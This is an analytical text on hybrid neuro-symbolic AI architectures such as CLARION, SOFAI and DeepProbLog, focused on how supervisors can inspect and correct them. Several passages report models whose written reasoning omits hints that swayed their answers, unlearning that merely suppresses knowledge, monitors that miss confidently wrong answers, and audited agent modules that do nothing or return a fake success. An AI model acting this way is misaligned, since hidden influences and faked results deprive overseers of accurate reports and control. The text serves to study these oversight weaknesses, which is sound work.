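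Suppose the cart chooses between two actions, and the network and the rules are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, and the alarm catches 95% of the network's mistakes. If the rules have inherited 80% of those mistakes, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and the alarm catches only 20% of them.

The second pair would look better because its levels agree in 98% of cases, compared with only 90.5% for the independent pair. Rules with high fidelity to the network describe it well, but they are poor at catching its errors because they usually make the same ones. An overseer who wants both a description of the network and a check on it would need two sets of rules.

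Rules written by people are a better choice for the check. A safety officer can draw on accident reports and on situations that the cart has never met, and her mistakes don't come from the network. But her rules are not fully independent, because their conditions use the same input readings as the network, so a broken distance sensor would cause errors in both. She may also share assumptions with the engineer who designed the rewards, just as students at different universities made the same mistakes in geometry.

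Extracted rules can still show that the network has changed. If an engineer saves this month's rules and compares them with next month's network, a disagreement may reveal a new behavior before it causes an accident. Many disagreements would be false alarms, since rules with a fidelity of 95% disagree even with an unchanged network on 500 of every 10,000 decisions they cover. The comparison would also miss any change in states where no rule applies.

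### Editing and unlearning in language models

Engineers face a similar problem when they want to remove a fact or a skill from a language model, although the model has no separate store of rules to delete. Model editing changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question. Unlearning trains the model to stop giving certain answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. Both can change what the model writes while leaving much of the old knowledge in the weights, as the veto does in the cart.

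Researchers usually test whether a model has lost knowledge by trying to bring it back. In many tests up to 2025, a little further training restored much of what a model had apparently unlearned, sometimes even when the training text did not contain the missing facts. A model never trained on the material would have needed far more training, so the unlearned model had probably suppressed the knowledge rather than lost it. Rewording a question, or rounding the weights to save memory, could also bring back the old answers. Some newer unlearning methods slow this relearning considerably.

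Editing one fact in a model often leaves related facts unchanged. If an engineer edits a model to place a company's head office in Rome instead of Paris, the model may answer "Rome" when asked where the office is but still apply French employment law to it. Like the cart's overseer, the engineer has changed one copy of the knowledge and left others that lead to the old conclusion.

Leaving material out of the training data has generally worked better than trying to remove it from the trained model. But developers have to know in advance what to leave out, and the model can still use the material if a user supplies it.

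If the old knowledge comes back, the removal failed, but if it does not, the testers may only have tried the wrong method of recovering it. The cart's overseer has an easier job because the network has an output unit for the action "drive on", and she can read its value in every state she is worried about, whereas a language model has no output unit for a particular fact or skill.

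## Clarion with a language model as its bottom level

In 2025, Sun published a redesign of CLARION that replaces the small networks at the bottom level with large language models (LLMs). Because an LLM answers in text, the overseer of the warehouse cart could no longer read off a value for driving on. She could still calculate how likely the LLM is to write "drive on" after a given prompt, but a differently worded prompt might give a different figure.

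### Why the small networks had to go

CLARION's networks had three layers, which Sun considers far too few to hold a person's intuitions and instincts. Such networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases older knowledge. The old CLARION could not communicate in ordinary language, and its levels could interact in only a few ways when solving a problem. Sun wants cognitive architectures to move beyond small laboratory tasks, and an LLM has a vast amount of everyday knowledge from its training text, such as where people keep their knives.

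The new version puts separately trained LLMs into the four subsystems:

| Subsystem | What the language model does | What the top level does |
|---|---|---|
| Action-centered | Picks actions "by instinct" | Applies action rules and prompts the model |
| Non-action-centered | Reasons intuitively from general knowledge | Stores explicit facts and reasons from them |
| Motivational | Computes the strength of each drive | Holds the goals |
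| Metacognitive | Reflects on finished attempts | Orders new attempts and decides when to stop |

Another module, which may also be an LLM, calculates the agent's reward from how well events have satisfied its drives. The owner's wishes therefore affect the reward only as far as the drives reflect them. Sun expects human-like motives to improve an LLM's alignment with human values but describes no test of this.

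The levels also need a common medium. Sun considers keeping the old scheme, in which activation passed between chunks and their features, but finds it too limiting for LLMs. He chooses natural language, leaving aside embeddings (the lists of numbers that LLMs use internally) because they would need a much longer treatment. The top level sends the LLM a prompt, and the LLM replies in text. Sun compares this to the inner speech described by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, with the explicit mind questioning the implicit one.

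This helps a supervisor, who can read every message between the levels. But the messages are less exact than a chunk such as hazard-1, which stood for two sensor readings. If the top level puts "an obstacle is too close" in a prompt, the LLM's weights determine what counts as too close, and that may vary with the rest of the prompt.

### Fetching a knife

Sun illustrates the design with an agent asked to bring a knife in an unfamiliar house. The top level of the action-centered subsystem searches its rules and finds nothing relevant. It also prompts its LLM for an action, but the LLM has no information about this house and recommends thinking about the problem first.

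The agent then passes the goal and the steps taken so far through working memory to the non-action-centered subsystem. The top level there has no useful facts either, so it prompts a second LLM, which suggests trying the kitchen. This suggestion returns through working memory, and the agent goes to the kitchen. It repeats much the same procedure to narrow down where the knife might be.

When the agent delivers the knife, it receives an internal reward for satisfying drives such as achievement. The reward trains the LLM that chooses actions, and the agent extracts rules for its top level. If an attempt goes badly, the metacognitive LLM writes notes on what went right and wrong, and the agent reads them before trying again.

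All the useful ideas in this example come from LLMs. The top level queries them and has no rule of its own to contribute until the task is over, so a supervisor who checked the agent's rules before its first task would find none about knives.

An appendix specifies how the agent would work. For each action, the program chooses at random between the top level, if it has relevant knowledge, and a prompt to the LLM. As with the older form of stochastic selection, the agent could therefore break a rule such as "never walk towards a person with the blade pointing forward" whenever the program selects the LLM. Sun lists the veto among the interactions that a new architecture should consider, and describes the top level correcting or replacing an LLM's result, but the appendix's procedure for choosing actions does not include a veto.

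For reasoning, the program collects the results of both levels and may then use another LLM to merge them. As with the older ways of combining the levels, a log would need to include the separate results as well as the merged text.

The agent can extract rules in two ways. The first is a simpler form of the older statistical method. When a rule succeeds, the program removes parts of its condition. If a rule fails, the program restores the previous version, or deletes the rule if there isn't one. The second is to prompt the LLM to write rules.

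Sun suggests that extraction might use only part of the information behind an action, leaving out past episodes and the notes on earlier attempts. This could produce misleading rules. Suppose the agent looks for a knife in the garage because its notes record that the kitchen had none. The extracted rule might be "IF someone asks for a knife, THEN go to the garage", which omits the condition that the kitchen had no knife.

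An engineer can teach the LLM a rule by rewarding it for following the rule, training it on examples, or putting the rule in its prompt. A rule in the prompt is the easiest to undo, because deleting the sentence removes that copy. Training puts a second copy in the weights, which creates the same double-storage problems that the cart's overseer faced.

Sun's paper provides a design and examples, but no measurements. It does not report how often such an agent completes a task, how well its rules match its behaviour or whether it does better than an LLM alone. This is a common gap. *NL2GenSym* (2025), which uses LLMs to write rules for Soar, says that most research in its area focuses on conceptual frameworks.

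### Rules from a sentence encoder

Killian and Sun (2025) tested one part of the design in a small experiment. In *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, they put a language model called SBERT at the bottom level and extracted rules about short word sequences. SBERT turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The experiment is only a first step because SBERT is much smaller than an LLM and does not write text.

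The task was to predict personality from 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays. SBERT converted each essay into 768 numbers, and a small network used them to predict whether the writer was high or low in openness to experience. After training, the researchers froze the network and looked at the essays it had classified correctly. They hid a few consecutive words at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. The word sequences that worsened the prediction most when hidden became rules for predicting high or low openness, and the program deleted rules that succeeded too rarely.

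The program then used the rules only for the kind of prediction where they had beaten the network on the training essays. In the three published examples, this was low openness.

| Example | Correct with network alone | Correct with network and rules | Essays covered by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 of 494 | 315 of 494 | 17% |
| 2 | 294 of 494 | 298 of 494 | 22% |
| 3 | 154 of 247 | 156 of 247 | 47% |

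The gains are two to four essays per run. The researchers picked these examples because the rules had helped, and they call the results preliminary. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction method runs, but gives little reason to expect it to improve predictions.

The method is better for inspection than the old algorithm, which put every input into a new rule. Hiding words tests whether the network's prediction depended on them.

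The conditions of these rules are harder to interpret than they look, though. A rule also applies to phrases that SBERT represents as sufficiently similar to the printed one, so a supervisor would have to run SBERT to find out which phrases those are. And because the rules decided only predictions of low openness, when a rule for high openness matched, the network had made the decision and the rule had no effect on it.

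### Can trained intuition prove theorems?

Sun puts LLMs at the bottom level because he thinks they capture implicit processes and little else. Sun (2024) points out in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* that people often voice an intuition a phrase at a time without planning the sentence, much as an LLM produces text. LLMs can handle some symbols and structure, but human intuition can too, so he sees no need to assume that LLMs contain anything more than implicit processes.

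Later that year, Sun collected experimental evidence comparing LLMs with people in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024). In a test of predicting other people's false beliefs, an LLM was right 74.5% of the time and humans 82.7%. Another LLM, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct conclusion was also believable. Sun concluded that LLMs of the time could not do rigorous logical reasoning, but left open whether larger ones would. He warned against confident predictions, recalling that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had expected computers never to beat the best chess players.

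In 2026, LLMs wrote computer-checked proofs of major theorems, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit rules, so it is no longer plausible that LLMs have only a limited ability to work with symbols.

Sun had already answered this kind of objection in 2025, when some models were doing well at mathematical reasoning. He argued that people can train their intuition too. An experienced logician can reason correctly without consciously going through the steps, and a chess master may see a good move before analysing any. Good reasoning is therefore not enough to show that a system has more than intuition.

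This reply protects the premise but makes it hard to test. If even a correct proof of a famous theorem counts as intuition, it is unclear what an LLM could do that would not. Sun's own 2024 account suggests a better test, because it describes intuition as needing no step-by-step control and little working memory. The chess master fits this description, but an LLM that writes out hundreds of steps and uses the earlier ones to produce the later ones does not, provided its answer depends on those steps.

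The proofs are also compatible with a two-level design because the checker is a separate, explicit program that rejects faulty steps. Sun gives the top level a similar role.

Sun's second argument matters more to a supervisor. He would keep a separate symbolic system even if LLMs could do all symbolic processing, because people want transparency and control, which LLMs do not provide. This argument requires the symbolic system to remain separate, but in his 2025 design, an LLM may choose the action, write the rule for it and merge the rule's conclusion with its own.

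### One source for the action, the rule and the explanation

Suppose an LLM steers the cart around shiny patches of floor, and an engineer prompts it to write down its rules. It writes "avoid wet floors, because the wheels may slip". This is good advice that probably appeared many times in the training text. But the cart also avoids dry, polished floors, so the rule misdescribes the cart's behavior. If the engineer asks the same LLM to explain a detour, it may well say that the wheels could slip. The rule and the explanation then agree, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate, because both come from the same weights.

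The engineer can test the rule by sending the cart over wet, dull floors and dry, shiny ones. He could also look inside the model. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) criticises most existing methods for producing rules that only imitate an LLM's decisions and proposes tying the rules to particular neurons.

Many LLMs also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines such reasoning as faithful if information passes from the prompt to the answer through the written steps. If information can also bypass these steps, they may look convincing without being the computation that produced the answer.

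Researchers often test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

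Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

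These percentages depend partly on the method of classification, since the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. They also may not apply beyond planted hints, which are an unusual influence, because a model could report the influence of a prompt's ordinary contents more or less often.

In Young's keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did. If an LLM in Sun's CLARION design passed only its final answer to working memory, the top level would receive the less informative text, and so would a supervisor who read the messages between the levels. The log should therefore include the preliminary reasoning too.

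Other evidence is more encouraging. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But the review also cites work in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

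Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written steps by changing them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors into the reasoning and observing the effect on the rest of the output. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the altered step, although it may instead have corrected the error. The paper's title indicates that the causal role of the reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task.

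*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar, and only the final statement of what the answer was based on changed. Most of that reasoning therefore cannot explain why the model chose one answer over the other. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed with its answer.

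These findings suggest that Sun's premise is too simple. On a hard problem, an LLM may depend on its written steps, which makes them explicit reasoning by his criteria. On an easier one, it may reach the answer some other way and write steps that only appear to explain it. A supervisor can't tell the two cases apart by reading the text, so to check, she has to alter the steps or the prompt and run the model again.

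### Modules that do nothing

A supervisor also has to check whether the parts of a system do what their names suggest. For example, *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* argues that a written workflow saved by an agent resembles only CLARION's explicit level until the agent can run it with little computation, judge when it applies and do something else when it is unsafe. An agent that saves such workflows may therefore appear to have both of CLARION's levels when it has only the explicit one.

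Two studies from late 2026 checked such names against the code. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their predictions or criteria before collecting the relevant data. The first, *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined an LLM-based agent system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names such as "theory of mind", "causal reasoning" and "global workspace". For each module, the researchers asked what it computes, what kind of computation this is, whether the result reaches any output and what side effects the module has. A result counted as reaching the output only if it could affect what the program did or returned.

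None of the 25 modules influenced the program's decisions. In 18 of them, the result never reached any output. Four added only decorative text or unused data, two did real computation that the program discarded or replaced with a fake success, and one called an LLM but did not use seven results it had computed. The global workspace, which in psychological theory broadcasts the most important information to the rest of the mind, gave the same "consciousness score" to 200 different contents.

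Chen and colleagues then ran experiments on 11 of these modules and on one module from a second system. Of 61 predictions, 53 were right, five were wrong, two were partly settled and one was ambiguous. This success rate is less impressive because the researchers had usually read the code first and could see what would happen. The repairs are more informative, because a planning module that had solved one of 36 tasks solved all 36 after two rounds of them. So the audit had found a working method with faulty connections, and did not simply reject everything it examined.

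The study covers essentially one system. LLM agents did the initial reading of the code and recorded line numbers that others can check, but nobody measured how consistent their judgments were. For the 14 modules without experiments, the verdict depends on that reading alone.

The second study is broader and shallower. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Testability Gap*, took the 59 most popular Python projects on GitHub that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. Without running any code, they checked whether the program files named in each project's main documentation existed:

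- 13 projects (22%) named no files at all.
- 21 (36%) named only files that existed.
- 25 (42%) named at least one that did not. In the median project of this group, 8% of the named files were missing, and in the worst 79.5%.

To check whether files were missing only because the documentation was out of date, Chen and colleagues searched the projects' full public histories for 186 missing files. They found that 159 (85.5%) had never existed. Two projects account for 83 of those 159, so the figure reflects a few projects more than the typical one.

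The researchers had predicted that most projects would have missing files, that projects with more psychological vocabulary would have more of them, and that older architectures such as Soar and ACT-R would have fewer. The data did not support the first two predictions, although the first would hold if the 13 projects that named no files were excluded, since 54% of the rest had missing files. None of the five older architectures had missing files, but with so few of them the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.059).

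The census covers only popular projects in one programming language. The first audit also found that a file may exist and still do nothing. Only one of the 59 projects included tests that could prove the project's own claims wrong. Both studies come from the same group, and neither examined CLARION.

To ask the main question of the first audit about an agent built on Sun's design, a supervisor could change a rule and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the rules decide 40% of the cart's steps and both levels recommend braking near an obstacle. If she reverses the braking rule in a simulation, without retraining the LLM, the cart should drive on in about 40% of the steps near an obstacle. If it still brakes every time, the program isn't using the rule.

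## SOFAI: a monitor that chooses between fast and slow solvers

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI) contains two kinds of complete problem solvers, and a separate module, the monitor, selects which solver's answer the system uses. CLARION, by contrast, often mixes the recommendations of its two levels. Researchers at IBM and several universities based SOFAI on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

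*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a fast solver, such as a trained neural network, as one that relies only on past experience. A slow solver works through a problem in several steps, for example by search or logical inference. The fast solver answers every problem, while the slow solver runs only when the monitor calls it.

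The two kinds of solver correspond only loosely to CLARION's levels. A language model that writes out its reasoning can serve as the slow solver, so people cannot always read a slow solver's knowledge.

SOFAI also keeps a model of the world, which covers its environment, and a model of self, which records its past decisions, which solver made each one, and how well it turned out. CLARION's metacognitive subsystem adjusts settings throughout the architecture, whereas SOFAI's monitor stands outside the solvers. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025) gives a practical reason for this separation: engineers can add or remove a solver without notifying the others.

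### One decision in two stages

Suppose the warehouse cart has a neural network as its fast solver and a route planner as its slow one. The network proposes a narrow aisle, with a confidence of 0.9. In the 2025 version of SOFAI, the monitor first sets its trust in the network to the lower of the network's confidence and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint. If that share is 80%, trust is 0.8.

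The monitor compares trust with risk aversion, a setting from 0 to 1 that reflects how serious a mistake would be. At a risk aversion of 0.7, it accepts the aisle at once if the trip so far has gone about as well as usual. At 0.85, it moves to the second stage.

The second stage begins with the time available. If the planner usually needs two seconds and the cart has ten left, the cost of planning is 2/10 = 0.2. With only one second left, the cost would be 2, and the monitor accepts the network's answer whenever the cost exceeds 1. Otherwise, apart from an occasional random choice, it calls the planner if

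expected reward with the slow solver − expected reward of the fast answer ≥ cost − reflection

If the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.4 and reflection is zero, the gain of 0.3 is large enough to justify calling the planner, so the monitor calls it. If the rewards are 0.7 and 0.6, the gain of 0.1 is too small, and the cart takes the aisle.

Reflection is a correction that the monitor calculates between tasks. The monitor replays recent trips using only the slow solver and compares the results with what happened. If the slow solver would have done better, reflection rises. With reflection at 0.15, a gain of 0.1 would be enough to call the planner.

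### The grid experiments

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues tested SOFAI on ten random grids. The agent had to reach a goal one move at a time without knowing where the goal was or what the constraints were. The constraints covered 18 cells and four of the eight directions of movement. The agent lost 4 points for each move and 50 for breaking a constraint, and earned 10 for reaching the goal. Each move had a one-in-ten chance of ending in the wrong cell.

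The fast solver chose the move with the best expected reward in its records. The slow solver switched its attention between safety and speed until its preference for one move was strong enough. It took its scores for each move from earlier Q-learning on the grid, with and without the constraints, so it began with information that the fast solver lacked.

The table gives averages per trip for the main experiment and for a second series on a faster computer.

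| Agent | Main: reward | Time | Moves | Second: reward | Time | Moves | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver only | −622 | 26 ms | 21.6 | −1,234 | 13 ms | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Slow solver only | −208 | 236 ms | 11.5 | −158 | 101 ms | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| SOFAI | −156 | 100 ms | 16.3 | −211 | 57 ms | 41.9 | 0.4 |

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI as better than either solver on reward, length and time, but its figures for the main experiment show SOFAI ahead of both only on reward. In the second series, the slow solver earned more reward than SOFAI, which broke far fewer constraints but took four times as many moves. More consistently, SOFAI took about half the slow solver's time or less and earned much more reward than the fast solver.

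The monitor can also compensate for a bad fast solver. In the main experiment, a fast solver that moved at random averaged −3,245 points alone, but SOFAI with the same solver averaged −213. In the second series, this compensation depended heavily on the factor in the check on how the trip is going. With the factor at 0.5 and no reflection, the monitor called the slow solver for 5% of moves, and SOFAI broke 26 constraints per trip, compared with 27 for the random solver alone. At 0.95, it called the slow solver for 24% of moves and broke about ten.

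### Planning, and checking the answer itself

In planning problems, the monitor can test an answer before using it. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) tested SOFAI on 700 block-stacking problems, with 60 seconds for each. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model fine-tuned to write plans, whose confidence is the average probability of the tokens in its plan. The slow solver was Fast Downward, a conventional search program. The monitor multiplied Plansformer's confidence by its average past correctness. Before adopting a plan, the monitor also counted how many goals the plan would achieve.

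SOFAI solved 671 problems and Fast Downward alone solved 586, but a plan counted as a solution even if it achieved little more than half the goals. This standard probably explains part of the gain. On a second set of 240 problems about what several agents know, the specialised planner EFP 2.0 alone solved 149. A version of SOFAI whose fast solver picked an old plan at random solved 181, and the best version solved 222.

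*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* reports a stricter test, in which plans had to achieve every goal. On 600 problems of six kinds, SOFAI found correct plans for 84%, compared with 76% for Fast Downward alone, in about half the time. When LPG replaced Fast Downward as the slow solver, SOFAI could not improve correctness, because LPG alone solved every problem, in 0.7 seconds on average. SOFAI took 2.4 seconds, but 76% of its plans were as short as possible, compared with 46% of LPG's.

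*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI-LM, in which both solvers are language models. The fast solver was an ordinary model, and the slow solver was one trained to reason at length. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. The monitor checked each answer, listed the clashes and prompted the fast model to try again, up to 15 times. If the fast model still failed, the monitor called the reasoning model.

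On networks of 25 points, SOFAI-LM solved 42% of the problems and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. In a test of repairing faulty Python programs, the figures were 70% and 37%. Both models had only eight billion parameters, so current models might give a different result. In these tests, though, the fast solver with a reliable check did much better than the reasoning model without one. The published procedure doesn't check the reasoning model's answer before returning it, although an engineer could run the same check on it.

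### Inspecting the choice of solver

SOFAI's records can show which solver made each decision, and a log of the monitor's numbers would show why the monitor chose that solver. An entry such as "fast solver, trust 0.8, risk aversion 0.7" faithfully explains why the monitor accepted the aisle, but not why the network proposed it. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) found 36 architectures that keep records of their own processing, for purposes such as diagnosing errors, but no shared standards for evaluating them.

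If only the slow solver's reasoning is readable, the log contains readable reasoning for a smaller share of decisions as the system gains experience and uses the fast solver more. In the main grid experiment, the fast solver made most of the moves after about 150 trips. In an earlier version, described in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), this took about 450 trips.

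A supervisor should also compare the log with the code, because the published formula for checking the trip does not match the published results. Rewards on the grid are almost always negative. If trips usually have −100 points by a certain cell, the 2025 formula sends the monitor to its second stage when the current trip is below 0.95 × −100 = −95. Lowering the factor to 0.5 raises the limit to −50, which should increase calls to the slow solver, but in the experiments it reduced them.

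The 2022 version divides the trip's reward by the average and goes to the second stage if the result is low. This works backwards when rewards are negative. If the average is −100, a terrible trip at −200 gives 2 and passes, while a good one at −50 gives 0.5 and goes to the second stage. The 2025 results fit this version better, but only the code, which is public, can show which comparison the program made.

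### Correcting a solver that the monitor trusts

Suppose a supervisor bans the cart from an aisle by adding a rule to the planner. The network still proposes the aisle, and the rule has no effect until the monitor calls the planner. The network's good record delays that call. If 950 of its 1,000 past moves broke no constraint and its next 20 all break the ban, its record falls only from 95% to 93%. The supervisor would need to reset the record or reclassify old trips through the aisle as violations.

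She would also have to correct the network. The grid's fast solver averages over all its records, so old rewards for using the aisle would keep influencing it. Plansformer does not learn while SOFAI runs. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) describes a robot planner whose fast network learns from the slow solver's successes, but its periodic retraining also includes the original examples. If some of those use the banned aisle, retraining could teach the network the old route again.

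### Constraints that depend on a call

SOFAI can still violate constraints when risk aversion is set to its maximum. That setting sends every move to the second stage, but the monitor still weighs the slow solver's benefit against the resources it would use. With a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time, raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 reduced violations on the grid from 1.75 to 0.94 per trip. Even at the maximum, the slow solver made only about a third of the moves. Using it for every move would not have prevented all violations, because it also breaks some constraints when it trades safety for speed.

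The robot planner has a stricter monitor, which accepts a fast route only after checking that it reaches the goal without a collision. If the route fails, the monitor calls a slow solver. If the slow solver finds nothing satisfactory in time, the system returns to the best fast proposal instead of stopping, even though that proposal has already failed the check. A rule that could block an action from either solver would apply whichever solver the monitor chose.

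### When the fast solver is confidently wrong

The monitor's first stage depends on a good estimate of how far to trust the fast solver. In the 2022 version, the fast solver's confidence in a move depended on how often it made that move in the same place and how little the rewards varied. This formula measured habit and consistency, so a bad move could also get high confidence. For example, a move made 90% of the time got a confidence of 1 if it incurred exactly the same penalty every time.

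The 2025 version limits trust to the solver's record. This helps when the solver is generally poor, but less when it is usually right but always wrong in one place, because the record covers all its moves. A cart that breaks a rule at one crossing and almost never elsewhere could still have a 95% record when it reaches that crossing.

Reflection can reveal such mistakes by replaying old trips, but in the published procedure it affects only the second stage. If trust exceeds risk aversion and the trip is going well, the monitor accepts the answer before reflection can affect the decision. The random choice between solvers, meant to ensure some exploration, also happens only in the second stage and becomes rarer as risk aversion rises.

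In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) measured how informative such confidence is. He asked small, fast decision models what to do in situations from the computer game *Doom* and compared their answers with those of a rule-based expert. Five models had similar accuracy, between 54% and 60%. But the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same model ranged from 60% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%.

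The model that scored 89% dropped to 52% when Bailo compared only answers from the same kind of situation. It was confident in fights, which it handled well, and unsure at exits, which it handled badly. A monitor could use the model's confidence to decide which kinds of situation to hand over, but not to identify the wrong answers within one kind.

Even a perfectly calibrated solver can give the monitor no basis for choosing which answers to check. This happens, for example, when a solver is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6. Imperfect confidence can still be useful. When Bailo passed the least confident decisions to a reasoning model, accuracy rose by 13 percentage points more than when he passed the same number chosen at random. The advantage was 8 points when he shuffled the order of the options.

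*Think²* (2026) uses a router that judges the problem instead of the answer. The paper acknowledges that the router, which relies on surface features of a task, can mistake a hard task for a simple one. *SOMA* (2026) reverses SOFAI's roles by having a fast model monitor a slow model's reasoning, but notes that the fast models' probabilities still need careful calibration and thresholds.

The best remedy is to check the answer itself, as the planning systems do. But Khandelwal and colleagues point out that each kind of problem needs its own check. The check, like a veto, also depends on what the system perceives.

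Where no such check exists, an engineer could send a random sample of confident answers to the slow solver. This finds errors slowly if they are rare. If 2% of confident answers are wrong and the monitor samples one in a hundred, the sample will include about one wrong answer for every 5,000 confident decisions.

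## Networks that recognise facts and rules that decide

SOFAI's monitor can accept a network's answer without consulting any rule. In another kind of hybrid, the network only identifies what is present, such as a red light or a pedestrian, and explicit rules draw the conclusion. Unlike CLARION's bottom level, the network has no direct influence on the conclusion, so a rewritten rule takes full effect on the next case. But the rules rely entirely on the network's output, and the usual training rewards correct conclusions, which does not guarantee that the output "pedestrian" means a pedestrian.

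### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming language of the same name for building such hybrids. The language introduces the neural predicate, a logical statement such as "this image shows a 3" whose probability comes from a neural network. In the paper's best-known test, a program receives two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The engineer writes one rule: the sum is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and Z = X + Y. The network only has to recognise single digits.

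Suppose it gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 4, and the second 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 4. The program multiplies the probabilities for each pair of digits and adds up the pairs that have the same sum:

- 7 can only be 3 + 4, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.
- 8 can be 3 + 5 or 4 + 4, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.
- 9 can only be 4 + 5, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

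The program answers 8.

The training examples give the sums but not the individual digits. If the right answer here is 8, training adjusts the network to make 8 more probable. Raising the probability that the first image is a 3 helps in proportion to 0.6, the probability that the second is a 5. Raising the probability that the first is a 4 helps in proportion to 0.4, the probability that the second is also a 4. Training therefore favours 3 for the first image only because the network already gave 5 a higher probability than 4 for the second. If it had given 4 the higher probability, training would have favoured 4 + 4.

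Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary image network that sorted each pair of digit images into one of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned in fewer steps and scored higher. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program, though somewhat less accurately because recognition errors accumulate. The ordinary network could not handle the longer inputs.

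### Correcting what the network reports

A person can change the program's answer without changing the network or the rule. If they tell the program that the first image is a 4, the probability of 9 rises to 0.6 and that of 8 falls to 0.4, so the answer changes from 8 to 9.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the more practical example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. For one image, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the program gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. A supervisor who sees that the "red light" is a van's tail light can set the probability of a red light to zero. The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.2, and the car drives on.

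Concept bottleneck models allow the same kind of correction. A network first predicts concepts that people have named, and the final answer depends only on those. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 with experiments on grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds. When they corrected errors in the predicted concepts, such as a missed bone spur, the final answers became significantly more accurate. But the corrections came from the labels in the data, so the result assumes a corrector who is always right.

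The effect of a correction is harder to predict in a concept bottleneck model than in DeepProbLog, because the last step is usually a learned layer instead of a written rule. Suppose a car stops when its learned score is above zero, and the score is 2.0 for a red light plus 0.6 for a pedestrian, minus 1.0. If there is no red light and the network misses a pedestrian, a supervisor who corrects the error raises the score from −1.0 to −0.4, and the car still doesn't stop, although it would under the written rule.

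The number of corrections matters too. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained concept bottleneck models on three tasks, with human labels for only some of the concepts. The models scored between 44 and 61 out of 100 on concept F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A supervisor would therefore have had a great deal to correct. Marra and colleagues mention a newer type that takes its concepts from pretrained models instead of human labels. This saves labelling work, but if the pretrained model applies a concept differently from the supervisor, the new model will too.

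In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that correcting one layer of concepts may not be enough in a long computation, and that a language model needs several readable checkpoints, each of which affects everything after it. In one of his examples, a company could check the amount of a refund before its system pays. If the amount is wrong, the company needs earlier checkpoints to find out whether the system misread the receipt or the refund policy. Yang reports no experiments, but he cites a 2026 study by Basu and colleagues in which methods for steering a finished language model from outside did not reliably correct its outputs, even though the model represented the relevant information internally.

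### Right answers from wrong facts

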